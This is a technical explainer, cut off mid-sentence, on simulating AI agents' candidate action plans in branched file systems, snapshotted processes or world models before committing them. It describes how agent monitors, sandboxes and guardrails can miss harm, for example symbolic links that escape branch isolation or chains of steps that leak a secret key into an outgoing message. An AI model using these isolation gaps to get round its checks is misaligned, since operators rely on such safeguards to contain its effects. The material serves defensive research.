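# Evaluating candidate action plans of AI agents by simulating them before execution

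## What it means to simulate a plan before executing it

Simulating plans before execution is a safeguard for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on other systems as well as write text. An agent, or a group of agents, proposes several ways to carry out a task. Software then tries each proposal on a separate copy of the files, accounts and services it would affect, or a model predicts the effects. The proposals are compared by predicted harm and number of operations to decide which one, if any, takes effect on the real systems.

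### Agents, tool calls, states and plans

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding", and notes that agents work with much less human oversight than earlier systems did.

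*How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes what happens at each step. The model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, a call might name the file-deletion tool and give the path of a file. Ordinary code, never the model itself, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then emits its next request. This repeats until the model stops calling tools.

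When a model requests a tool call, nothing happens until the surrounding code acts on it. The developer can have that code run the call at once, show it to a person for review, refuse it, or try it somewhere harmless first. But some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's application usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

The state of an environment is whatever about it can affect what happens next. For a file server that means the files with their contents and permissions, the free space, the running programs and the jobs due to start tonight. An action turns one state into another. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), an overview of ways to give agents feedback short of the real thing, writes a prediction of that change as

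$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{WM}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\mathcal{WM}$ is a world model, which predicts the next state. The hat marks a predicted state. Executing the action produces the actual next state in the live environment, meaning the real files, accounts, services and people that the action affects.

Many agents act without a plan, choosing an action, looking at the result and choosing again, a pattern called ReAct (reason and act). *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the alternative, in which a planner writes out the whole sequence of steps before anything runs, as a numbered list or in a machine-readable format, and a separate executor carries them out. A candidate plan is a proposed sequence of this kind. A ReAct agent can also produce one by acting freely in a copy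 of the live environment and recording its tool calls, which then serve as a plan for the live environment itself.

### An example: freeing space on a file server

Suppose that a company's file server has almost run out of space and the administrator asks an agent to free some. The agent proposes three plans. Plan A deletes an old folder with a single command. Plan B copies 40 files to an archive, verifies each copy and then deletes each original. Plan C compresses 11 log files and restarts a service. If an operation is one action by the agent, such as copying or checking one file, then A takes 1 operation, B takes 120 and C takes 12.

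There is also a payroll job, a scheduled program that calculates wages, which sometimes reads files in the folder that plan A deletes. The command in plan A contains the folder's name but nothing about payroll.

A is clearly better by operation count, but its safety depends on the payroll job. The direct way to test that is to delete the folder and see whether payroll still runs on payday. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* lists this among the basic problems with learning from the real environment: feedback arrives after the action, and an agent that wrongly submits a form, deletes a record or sends a message often cannot undo it.

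### The procedure

The method replaces the direct experiment with five steps.

1. Propose several candidate plans. They can come from several agents or from repeated sampling of one. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARTIS*, a framework for rehearsing tool use in a simulated environment, let an agent make its attempts one after another, so that each can avoid the mistakes of the earlier ones, or all at once, which is faster but can yield near-duplicates.

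2. Copy or model the starting state. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a file system that branches for this purpose. The original becomes read-only while branches exist, and every branch gets its own view of the files. All plans then start from the same point, so a difference between two outcomes comes from the plans. Where nobody can copy the environment, a world model has to stand in for it.

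3. Simulate each plan separately. If plans A and B shared one copy of the server, the space that A frees would count in B's favour, and either plan could trip over the other's changes.

4. Score and compare the outcomes. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) rates a candidate action $a_i$ from the present observation $o_t$ by $Q(o_t, a_i) = r' - \lambda_{\text{step}} + \gamma \hat{V}(o')$: the predicted immediate reward $r'$, minus a fixed charge for taking a step, plus the estimated value of the situation $o'$ that would follow, discounted by $\gamma$. The charge makes a long route pay for its length, which is an early form of counting operations. Other systems score a finished plan in one go. In an example from *BranchBench* (2026), a study of databases that fork for agents, an agent assigns every pending order to a warehouse on a branch and then rates the complete assignment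 with a single query.

5. Commit one plan or none. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, define the moment of commitment exactly: an effect commits when it becomes durable or visible from outside, beyond the point where the software can roll it back automatically. A changed file commits when it reaches the real workspace, and a message commits when it goes out.

Wang and Zheng provide a pattern, BestOfN, that follows all five steps. It runs N candidates on separate branches and commits the one with the highest score. Another of their patterns, Speculate, commits the first candidate that succeeds, without comparing candidates.

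To allow for the "or none" in the last step, the procedure needs a limit on acceptable harm as well as a ranking, because some plan always ranks first, even when every plan is bad. If A, B and C all exceed the limit, the agent returns to the administrator without executing any of them. Some simulations are even meant to be discarded entirely. *BranchBench* describes a supply-chain agent that forks a database into 1,000 branches, simulates 30 days of orders on each to estimate shortages, and then discards them all.

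Systems also differ in what they carry over from the simulation. When a branch commits in Wang and Zheng's design, the files that the trial run produced become the real files. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) simulates sequences of tool calls in a world model and carries over the selected calls with their parameters, which the agent then executes. Zeng and colleagues' agent carries over only advice, in the form of a plain-language recommendation condensed from its simulated attempts. It reads the recommendation and acts once in the real environment, with no further simulation and no rollback. Its real tool calls need not match those of any simulated attempt.

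### Four safeguards that look similar

Reading a plan for danger takes less work than simulating it, and many systems do only that. Del Rosario and colleagues provide for a verifier, a person or a program that inspects the plan before the executor starts. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) automates the inspection. Its monitor receives the plan as a list of steps, each with its tool, arguments, permissions and a flag for irreversibility. Before any tool runs, the monitor applies nine rules and computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from nine features of the plan. A monitor like this could well flag plan A, because deleting a folder is hard to reverse. It would flag the deletion of a folder that nobody has opened in ten years for the same reason, because the plan's text does not show what the deletion would do to this server. Reading and simulation can also rank plans differently.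 *IFPV* (2026), a study of military planning, reports that a language model ranked a plan fourth of seven and that the plan then failed in simulation.

Other safeguards check one action at a time. *ToolSafe* (2026) evaluates each proposed tool call just before it would run, based on the user's request and the history so far, and *CARE* (2026) does the same for shell commands. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines predictive guardrails, which are closer to simulation because they forecast what the next action would lead to. However, they also evaluate only a single action and don't compare alternatives.

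Chen and colleagues illustrate what such checks can miss with an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the on-call channel. Each step is a normal part of the job, but together they can put the key in the message. On 45 workflows with risks of this general kind, stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 before commit, while *Cordon*, which judges the task as a whole, stopped all 45. The team that built *Cordon* also built the stand-ins, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution. The argument for judging the whole task doesn't depend on that gap. In plan B, for example, deleting an original is fine if the check of its copy succeeded and a disaster if it failed, but the delete command looks the same either way.

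Another approach is to act first and undo the damage afterwards. Chen and colleagues distinguish local changes, which software can reverse, from external effects such as messages, which it can at best compensate for. But the per-file snapshots in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, do not capture what shell commands change, as Wang and Zheng point out. Restoring a deleted folder also does not correct errors that occurred while it was missing. If the payroll job ran during that time, some wages are already wrong. *WebATLAS* (2025) avoids the problem by looking up the likely result of a web action in a stored map of the site, so it runs no trial actions. *Cordon* is a borderline case. It applies local changes to a shadow state, holds outgoing messages back, and releases both after a check, which amounts to the five-step procedure with only one candidate.

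Testing an agent before release also involves running it somewhere harmless and checking the result. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) runs an agent through prepared cases, then uses a program to check the tool calls and the final state of the environment for violations. Such tests evaluate the agent's general conduct, whereas simulation before execution evaluates one plan in the current state of one environment. An agent that passed every prepared case can still propose a plan that would cause a violation.

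### Forerunners

Many command-line tools offer a dry run, an option that makes a command report what it would do without doing it. In PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, the option is called -WhatIf. Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* gives the example of a delete command that matches every file in a folder. With -WhatIf on, the command lists the three files it would delete, including importantfile.txt, but deletes none of them. Marquette warns that the setting does not always carry over to functions in other script modules, so a script can make real changes when its user expects only a preview.

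Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and networks from a written configuration, has a more elaborate version. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* says the command reads the current state of the remote systems, compares it with the configuration and lists the necessary changes without making them. An operator can save the plan and apply it later. HashiCorp cautions that other changes in the meantime can make the real effect differ from an earlier preview. Both tools preview a single plan and leave a person to judge it.

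Zeng and colleagues trace their approach to model predictive control, a method for controlling industrial processes such as those in chemical plants and refineries. The controller uses a model of the process to plan the best moves over a limited period, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. A bad forecast can therefore affect only one move before the next measurement. An agent that commits to a whole plan after one round of simulation loses this chance to correct errors along the way.

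### The argument in five premises

The argument for simulating plans first is that a plan that passes simulation will do less harm than the plan the agent would have carried out unchecked. This conclusion depends on five premises. If any of them fails, the chosen plan may still turn out fine, but the simulation no longer gives a reason to expect that.

1. The copy resembles the live environment where it matters. A copy of the file server can lack a great deal without spoiling the comparison. For plan A, it matters whether the payroll job is there.

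2. The predicted outcomes are right. If the simulation shows the folder gone, the logs smaller and the service running again, the same plan would bring about the same things from the same starting state. This premise carries most weight when a world model makes the prediction, because a model can start from a perfect description of the server and still forecast wrongly.

3. The scores track harm. A plan with a worse risk score would in fact do more damage to the people who depend on the server.

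4. The comparison picks the better plan. Given the scores and the counts of 1, 120 and 12 operations, the rule for weighing them arrives at the plan that a well-informed administrator would want.

5. The plan that takes effect is the plan that went through the simulation. The live run consists of the same actions, and it starts from a server that has not changed since the copy in any way that alters their effect.

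## Copying the starting environment

A copy of the file server that held only its files would show that plan A removes a folder, but not that payroll fails as a result, because no programs run in the copy. Whether the copy matches the live environment in the ways that matter therefore depends on how much the copying software duplicates, and files are easier to duplicate than running programs.

### What has to be in the copy

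A running program keeps much of its state in memory, along with open files and connections to other programs, and may never save that state to disk. *BunshinRL* (2026), which duplicates whole workspaces for training agents, covers desktop agents, whose workspaces can include a browser, several applications and the services behind them. Copying only the files misses what these programs hold in memory. Restarting the programs and repeating the agent's earlier tool calls does not reliably restore it, because timing, background activity and responses from remote services can differ the second time.

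Files and memory must also come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves a running process with data in memory that is no longer on the disk, while restoring only the process leaves it with data from files that have since changed. Similarly, a copy of the server that combines this morning's files with last night's payroll database could make a harmless plan fail or let a harmful one pass.

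A single tool call can also affect many parts of a system. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose single web request triggers code on a server. That code starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes a database, and the outcome depends on the contents and settings of all of these. Whoever builds the copy has to know about such connections beforehand. An administrator who had forgotten that payroll reads the old folder might well leave payroll out of the copy, and plan A would then pass.

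### How copy-on-write works

Simulating three plans requires three copies of the starting environment, and fully duplicating a large server three times would take a lot of time and storage. Copy-on-write avoids most of this duplication because the copies share the original, and the system stores only what each copy changes.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, apply this to a running container, which is a group of programs with its own isolated view of files, memory and network. The system handles memory in small blocks known as pages, each 4 KiB in size. Duplication then goes like this:

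1. At the moment of copying, the system duplicates no contents. The original and the copy refer to the same pages, and the system marks every page read-only in the hardware.
2. Both sides go on reading the shared pages as before.
3. When either side first writes to a page, the processor raises a fault, which hands control to the system.
4. The system allocates a new page, copies the old contents into it, makes it writable and lets the write go ahead there. The other side keeps the old page.
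5. Later reads and writes on the new page run at full speed, with no further intervention.

The time and memory needed to copy an environment now depend on how much of it a plan changes and hardly at all on its size. This helps because agents change little at each step. When Dong and colleagues measured agents repairing software, an average step altered 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues worked with a chip-design program that holds many gigabytes in memory. Cloning a session by saving and reloading it took 86.5 seconds, and their method cut that to 1.03 seconds. It also reduced the memory needed to run several sessions side by side by 31 to 72%.

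### Branching files: BranchFS and the proposed branch() call

BranchFS, the branching file system by Wang and Zheng, does the same with whole files. Each branch has a delta layer, a directory on disk that holds only that branch's changes. When a plan first modifies a file, BranchFS copies the entire file into the branch's delta layer and directs later reads and writes to that copy. To find a file, it looks in the branch's own layer, then in the layers of any parent branches, and finally in the original directory. When a plan deletes a file, BranchFS puts a marker called a tombstone in the delta layer and keeps the original file, because other branches still need it. A search that reaches a tombstone reports the file as deleted.

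Deleting the folder in plan A's branch doesn't free any disk space, because the original folder is still there. A script that measured free space on the disk would show no benefit from plan A, so the simulation has to add up the sizes of the files visible in the branch instead. Plan B's 40 archive copies could run out of room in the simulation if the delta layers are stored on the nearly full disk, even when the real archive has plenty of space. Wang and Zheng list running out of disk space among BranchFS's known limitations.

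To commit a branch, BranchFS applies the branch's deletions to the parent, copies over the changed files, and then invalidates all sibling branches. To abort a branch, it discards the delta layer, and the siblings remain valid. Branches can nest, and each commits only to its immediate parent. The agent could therefore test two ways of compressing the logs in branches nested under plan C's branch, and choose one before comparing plan C with A and B.

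Creating a branch in BranchFS took 292 microseconds with 100 files in the original directory, 317 with 1,000 and 310 with 10,000 (medians of ten trials). Committing one kilobyte of changes took about as long, and committing a megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds. Reads are slower than on the ordinary file system, at 1,655 megabytes per second against 8,800, but a mode that bypasses BranchFS for unmodified files recovers most of the lost speed. These delays matter little to an agent that waits between 0.1 and 10 seconds for each response from its model.

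The gaps in isolation are more worrying. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another, can point to an absolute path outside the branch. BranchFS doesn't redirect that path to a branched copy, so a trial that writes through the link could change the real file. BranchFS also does not isolate network traffic. If each of the three plans emails the staff during its trial, at least two of those emails will be about plans that nobody will carry out, and trying more candidates will add to them.

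To cover processes, Wang and Zheng propose a new system call (a request that a program makes to the core of the operating system) named branch(). A single call would create the branches and give each its own view of the files and, optionally, its own copy-on-write memory. The operating system would stop processes in one branch from signalling those in another, and on commit it would terminate every process in the losing branches. Existing process groups cannot guarantee this, because a process can leave its group. But branch() is still only a design, and the first planned prototype would postpone support for memory. All the measurements above are of BranchFS alone.

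By default, both BranchFS and branch() let the first branch to commit win. Wang and Zheng chose this rule because it avoids merging the results of different branches and suits work where nobody can predict which attempt will succeed. Stopping at the first success makes sense when several agents are trying to fix a bug and a good set of tests can check the fix. The same rule would be dangerous on the file server. Plan A is one command and would probably finish before plan B had archived its second file. If the only test is whether enough space is free, plan A would commit and delete the payroll folder before anyone could see the results of plans B and C.

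Unlike the other rule, BestOfN compares plans, because it commits nothing until every candidate has a score. Plan A's finished branch therefore has to wait while plan B works through 120 operations. TimeTravelContainer can pause the programs in an idle copy like this one, or move the pages that belong only to that copy to disk until someone needs them again. Waiting is more disruptive with BranchFS, because the original stays read-only in the meantime. This prevents conflicting changes, but colleagues who want to save files on the server must wait for the slowest plan.

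### Adding memory and processes: DeltaBox

DeltaBox copies files and process memory together. Between two actions, while the agent's process is idle, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and puts an empty layer on top. At the same point, it forks the process, creating a second one that shares the first's memory by copy-on-write, and keeps the second frozen as a template. To go back, it switches to the recorded file layers and forks the template again. It also writes the process to disk in the background, as a slower fallback in case it has to drop a template to save memory.

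Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on agents that repair open-source software by tree search, in which the agent repeatedly returns to earlier states to try something else. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds on average, all while the agent was already waiting for its model, and a restore took 1.86 milliseconds. E2B, a sandbox that saves whole virtual machines, took 1,072 milliseconds to checkpoint and 425 to restore. DeltaBox also started up to 64 copies from a single template in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, a more useful result for comparing plans. At that speed, almost all the time needed to try a plan goes to running it and to the model's own work.

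Checking a copy of the environment can alter it, because test programs leave caches and temporary files behind. DeltaBox therefore takes a checkpoint before it runs tests on a branch and restores that checkpoint afterward, so the next step starts from the state that the plan produced.

DeltaBox copies one folder and the agent's own processes, which suits software repair because almost everything relevant sits in the project folder. The branches share a virtual machine, and DeltaBox does not duplicate that machine's kernel, its network proxy or any file outside the copied folder. The payroll job is not in such a folder or among the agent's processes, so DeltaBox in this form would leave it out. TimeTravelContainer clones every process in a container, so it would include the payroll job if the job ran in the same container as the files. On a real company server, the job may well run somewhere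 else.

### Adding remote services: Planarian

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the restorable state to services on other machines, which an agent can observe and change only through the requests those services accept. The Planarian system takes snapshots of local files and processes and sends the agent's remote requests through a proxy. When the agent changes a database, the proxy expands the change into three statements, which save the affected rows, make the change, and record which rows it touched. The database runs all three as one transaction, so either all take effect or none does. To restore an earlier state, the proxy works through its log in reverse, restoring the saved rows and deleting the added ones. The proxy refuses any request that it cannot make reversible.

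The prototype added 3% to the completion time on 50 database tasks when it took a snapshot after every request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database. It handles only SQL databases, so it is still unclear how well the idea would work for calendars or ordering systems.

However, when changes are reversed afterwards instead of being made on a copy, the remote database really does change while the plan runs. If payroll reads it before the proxy has reversed the trial, it calculates wages from the trial's data. Guo, Chen and colleagues assume that nobody else affects the part of the service that the agent reads and changes, but a database shared by several departments would break this assumption. Plans also can't run in parallel, because Planarian bars a forked sandbox from any service whose changes it can only reverse, to keep the plans from interfering with each other. Neon and Dolt,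 two databases with built-in branching, avoid both problems because each plan can have its own branch of the data.

Experiments with video games by Guo, Chen and colleagues suggest that taking a snapshot can also affect the outcome. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier snapshots scored 15 times as high as one without snapshots. But agents also did better when Planarian took snapshots and never offered a rollback, a condition the researchers had added because taking snapshots can shift the timing of frames. A file server is less sensitive to timing than a platform game, but a scheduled job that starts while a snapshot freezes the server could still behave differently.

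### What no copy contains

Neon and Dolt can give each plan its own data because these databases support branches. An agent's user can't branch a bank, a supplier's ordering system or another company's mail server. After a restore, DeltaBox repeats harmless requests, such as downloading a software package. For requests that change a remote service, it depends on that service's cooperation.

Even with full cooperation, some effects of an action can't be undone or copied. Once a colleague has read an email, a correction has to be sent as a second email. A refund is another payment, and the recipient may already have acted on the first one. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that files tax returns, where one step both changes the records and submits a legally binding document. People's reactions are even harder to reproduce. If plan C restarts its service during office hours, an accountant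 may lose an hour of unsaved work, or someone may panic and restore the wrong backup. A copy of the server's state would not include these people or their reactions.

Builders of these systems can hold such effects back until commit, replace the service or person with a stand-in, or leave the action out of the simulation.

### Holding effects back until commit

*Cordon* intercepts a message just before it is sent, which is when Chen and colleagues count it as committed. It puts the message in an outbox with a record of its destination, the earlier results used in it, the permission it needs and a key that guards against sending it twice after a crash. File changes stay in the shadow state, where later steps of the plan can read them. After a successful check, Cordon commits the file changes as a unit but tracks messages separately, because it cannot take back a sent message. After a crash,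 it resends a dispatched message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

In Chen and colleagues' 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect every time, and the stand-ins for existing defences detected five of the effects only after they had committed. One workflow resembles plan A. In it, a cleanup command deletes a large number of files, which an ordinary sandbox would allow because they are all inside a folder that the agent may change. Cordon collected the deletions before applying them, then discarded them because their number exceeded a set limit. A similar limit would stop plan A if the old folder is large, but it would be based only on the number of deletions, not on their effect on payroll.

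Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it and whose effects it can observe, so they don't cover a plugin that makes changes through its own channel. To save time, Cordon's snapshots also skip folders that change often, such as .git, which stores a project's version history, so the check could miss damage there.

A simulation that holds a message back can't test anything that happens after the message is released, including the reply. Suppose that the archive in plan B belongs to a cloud storage company. The first upload stays in the outbox, so the next operation, which verifies the uploaded copy, has nothing to verify. The third operation deletes the original only if the verification succeeded, so the simulation gets stuck at the second of 120 operations. Holding effects back works badly for a plan that needs an answer halfway through, although it works well for one that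 ends with a notification.

### Using a stand-in

A stand-in supplies the missing answer, so the plan can continue. It can even replace a person. In *SPECMEM*, a paper on a system for speeding up tool calls, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through 278 customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer, so the agent's mistakes affected no real customers.

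The simulation then tests the plan only against behaviour that the stand-in's builder, or the model behind it, came up with. A stand-in for the cloud archive might confirm all 40 uploads, making Plan B look flawless, when the real archive would reject the last ten because the company has used up its storage allowance. In the live run, Plan B's verification step should catch the rejections and keep those ten originals, but the simulation never tested that part of the script, which might contain a bug. Stand-ins are most likely to be wrong about rare rejections and errors, which are also the situations where an untested plan does damage. A model that simulates the service has to predict its responses, so this option depends on the second premise as well as the first.

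### Leaving the action out

Planarian practices exclusion by refusing irreversible requests. Song and colleagues tested a gentler form, which delays an action instead of refusing it. Their system drafts the agent's next tool call from the user's past calls, and software can execute the draft before the model confirms it. A wrong draft that only reads data wastes some work, but one that transfers money does so before the model can reject it. Each tool therefore has a declared flag for whether early execution is safe, and a side-effect gate holds calls to tools not flagged as safe until the model confirms them.

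The flag concerns lasting harm, not whether a call is safe to repeat. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but a single wrong deletion can still do lasting harm. Song and colleagues count a call as safe if it only reads data, or if software can buffer or compensate for its effects. By that standard, a deletion inside a copy could be safe when the same deletion on the live server is not.

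The gate was tested on simulated streams of 400 tool calls, with no real money or files at stake. The simulated tools included 14 with irreversible effects and 7 safe ones. Each draft call repeated the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant a different object.

| Rule for executing drafts early | Wrong irreversible executions per stream | Early executions without irreversible harm |
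|---|---|---|
| Execute every accepted draft | 124 | 255 |
| Execute a risky draft only if it closely matches a past request | 40 | 244 |
| Execute only tools declared safe | 0 | 214 |

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the zero holds by construction, since a gate that never executes risky tools early cannot make a risky mistake early. The simulation measures how many correct drafts the gate delayed, about 41 per stream. The middle row is more informative because it shows that confidence was a poor guide to safety. Recorded calls from a standard benchmark confirmed this, as some wrong drafts came from past requests whose similarity to the new one was 0.9995 out of a maximum of 1.

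The zero also depends on correct flags. Correct flags are plausible for a tool that does one thing, such as transferring funds. A command line is much harder to label because the same tool can list a folder or erase it, and Song and colleagues accept that such tools need a decision for each call. A delayed call also still runs once the model confirms it. Confirmation establishes that the call was intended, but the call's consequences remain untested.

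A simulator that blocks all outside effects can also distort the choice among plans. Suppose a fourth plan emails the finance department to ask whether anyone still uses the old folder, and deletes the folder only after a reply. Most administrators would prefer this to plan A. But a simulator that bars email rejects the fourth plan at its first operation, while plan A, which sends nothing outside the server, runs to the end and receives a score.

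## Predicting outcomes without running the plan

A simulator could keep the fourth plan in the comparison by predicting the finance department's reply instead of blocking the email. But the prediction can be wrong, so the safeguard then depends mainly on the second premise, that the predicted outcomes are right.

A language model can predict the state an action would lead to, based on its training and its input. Alternatively, a program can compute how the action would change an explicit record of facts, such as who may read which document. Language models have been used this way since at least 2023, when the ToolEmu framework used one to emulate tools in safety tests of agents.

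### WebDreamer and the WMA agent

Tree search, with its repeated returns to earlier states, works on a test website that can be reset, but not on a real shop, where an agent cannot go back from a submitted order. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, replaced the real clicks with predictions. On each page, their system WebDreamer goes through the following loop:

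1. Propose several actions, such as clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into the search box.
2. Ask the language model to drop the proposals that are clearly irrelevant.
3. Predict the effect of each remaining action as a short description of what would change on the page. To look further ahead, the model also proposes a follow-up action on the predicted page and predicts the effect of that.
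4. Score each predicted sequence: 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track, 0 if it is wrong. The final score is an average over several predictions and scorings.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence on the real site, read the resulting page and start again.

The chosen action is therefore

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \ \mathrm{score}(\mathrm{sim}(o_t, a))$$

where $o_t$ is the current page and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the predicted sequence that begins with action $a$. This is model predictive control, with its usual chance to correct errors along the way, unless an action was irreversible. The score measures only progress toward the user's goal. On the file server it would give plan A a 1, since one command frees the space.

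On VisualWebArena, a set of 233 tasks on three resettable websites, an agent that did not look ahead completed 17.6% of the tasks, WebDreamer with GPT-4o completed 23.6%, and tree search completed 26.2%. WebDreamer took three to four minutes per task and tree search took 12 to 16. On 100 tasks from real websites, where tree search was not feasible, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37%. When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had the model rank the proposed actions directly, most of the gain disappeared, so the predictions helped beyond the effect of ranking alone.

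In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether the language models of the time could predict web pages. They showed four models a page and an action, and asked them to choose between the true next page and a similar-looking one from the same session. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. But knowing the outcomes clearly helped GPT-4o choose actions. It picked the right action out of ten 53% of the time without the outcomes and 73% of the time with them.

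Chae and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict outcomes for their WMA (world-model-augmented) agent. Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so a model trained to predict the whole next page mainly learns to copy. To avoid this, they compared each page with the next, listed the elements the action had added, deleted or updated, and trained the model to predict a short description of these changes. On 200 test tasks, the agent succeeded 22.0% of the time with this predictor and 14.5% with one trained on whole pages. The agent did no better with an untrained predictor (17.5%) than with none (18.0%).

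On the full WebArena benchmark, which has 812 tasks on replica websites, the trained predictor raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%. Tree search reached 19.2% but took about five times as long.

Those success rates are old, and current agents do far better, but the kinds of mistakes are more interesting. Chae and colleagues sorted 50 faulty predictions by hand. Of these, 42% included things that would not be there, such as products the shop doesn't sell. Another 26% got the workings of the page wrong, for example by expecting the right search results when the old search text was still in the box. A further 24% were true but too general to be useful. It would be easy to make this last mistake with plan A by predicting only that the folder will be gone and the disk will have more free space, which is correct but leaves out the effect on payroll.

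### Longer plans

WebDreamer and the WMA agent choose one action at a time, but a candidate plan for the file server can have 120 operations. Each prediction builds on the one before it, so mistakes accumulate. Suppose that a model predicts any single operation correctly 99% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The probability that it predicts every operation correctly is then 99% for plan A, $0.99^{12} \approx 89\%$ for plan C, and $0.99^{120} \approx 30\%$ for plan B. Real errors aren't independent, and many of them don't matter. Still, plan B, the careful plan, is the one for which the model is most likely to predict a failure that wouldn't happen.

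Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps, it still beat the agent that did not look ahead, but by less. They traced the decline to the follow-up actions the model proposed. It tended to propose whatever would help finish the task, even when the predicted page offered no such action, so every sequence began to look fairly promising. This makes plans harder to compare because it hides the differences between them.

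*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on short and long predictions. In a two-option test like that of Chae and colleagues, three models identified the next page 77 to 86% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81%, although a model of the same name had been close to chance in the earlier test. The sampled pages differed, and perhaps the model version did too, so little can be concluded from either score beyond its own test. For the longer task, the models wrote a complete procedure, and a judge model compared it with a tutorial for the website or program. Only 50 to 65% of the procedures matched.

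Mei and colleagues take this as evidence that language models lose accuracy over long horizons. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because guessing scores 50% on the two-option test and close to zero on the written procedures, and because writing a procedure is a different skill from predicting what a given one will do. Their better evidence is that, on the same tasks, WebDreamer's success rate levelled off at a horizon of about two steps and then fell as the horizon grew.

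R-WoM retrieves tutorials for the website or program and adds them to the predicting model's input. This shifted the best prediction horizon to about three steps. On desktop tasks that had tutorials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 28.5% of the time on its own, 31.2% with WebDreamer and 38.5% with R-WoM. The share of procedures that matched the judge's reference also rose, to between 85 and 95%, as expected, because the reference came from tutorials too.

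Mei and colleagues generated tutorials for desktop tasks that had none, using recordings of other agents' sessions. With these tutorials, R-WoM raised the completion rate by about 3.5 percentage points for each of three versions of Claude Sonnet. WebDreamer, which predicts outcomes without documents, slightly lowered the rate for the two older versions. The choice of model mattered more than either method. Without either one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 46% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 32%.

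Tutorials supply general knowledge about how software works. A model can learn from a manual, for example, that deletions on a certain kind of server bypass the recycle bin, which is useful to know. Manuals do not cover the details of one company's setup, such as which folder its payroll job reads, but these might be recorded in the administrator's own notes.

### Simulating a whole sequence of tool calls

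*MCP-Cosmos* comes closer to the five-step procedure, because its agents simulate whole sequences of tool calls before acting. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data. The tests used 24 tasks that each needed tools from two or three servers. The baseline was a ReAct agent that used the real tools without simulating them first. Each of the other agents combined one of three world models with one of two plan-search methods. A judge model scored most of the results.

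| | GPT-OSS-120B as planner, no world model | GPT-OSS-120B with a world model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as planner, no world model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements fulfilled (%) | 46.8 | 31.4–38.5 | 66.6 | 41.6–51.0 |
| Correct parameters (%) | 31.3 | 40.4–65.9 | 52.4 | 43.4–62.4 |
| Successful tool calls (%) | 77.7 | 100 | 83.7 | 100 |
| Tool calls per task | 7.0 | 1.5–2.8 | 29.8 | 1.1–7.9 |

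Every real call in the simulated plans succeeded, and the weaker planner chose much better parameters. But with both planners, the agents that simulated first did less of what the user had asked for. Wrong predictions may be only part of the reason. To save money, the experiment left out the step that revises a plan when reality differs from the prediction, so these agents could not adapt to what the tools returned. If a search tool returned nothing useful, for example, they would go on to the next call, whereas the baseline could search again.

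Whether the world models helped overall depends on the measure. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, the baseline had the best overall score, 56.6, while agents with world models scored at most 52.1. *MCP-Cosmos* also proposes a measure called Execution Quality, which rewards successful calls and a low number of calls. When this is included, the best agent with a world model leads the baseline by 61.5 to 52.9. Fewer failed calls are useful in an agent that can do damage, but a short plan that leaves the job half done is not obviously safer. The experiment did not cover write operations or destructive tools, so it gives no direct evidence on whether simulating a call would have exposed a harmful deletion.

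### Do simulators miss rare and costly failures?

Zeng and colleagues argue that models simulating tool calls miss failures, at least without special training. Most tool calls succeed, so a model can predict tool responses with high average accuracy and still miss nearly every failure. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulator can prevent harm.

In a simple first experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, rehearsed each task up to ten times before acting. When it rehearsed in the benchmark's actual environment, in effect a perfect simulator, accuracy rose with the number of attempts. When the model predicted the tool responses itself, accuracy was lower than with no rehearsal, and more attempts did not help.

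To get a better simulator, Zeng and colleagues collected 524 tools and recorded about 50,000 real calls and their results. They included weak agents because these make more mistakes, and they had language models read the tools' source code and write calls that would trigger the errors no agent had run into. In training, they then gave each example a weight of

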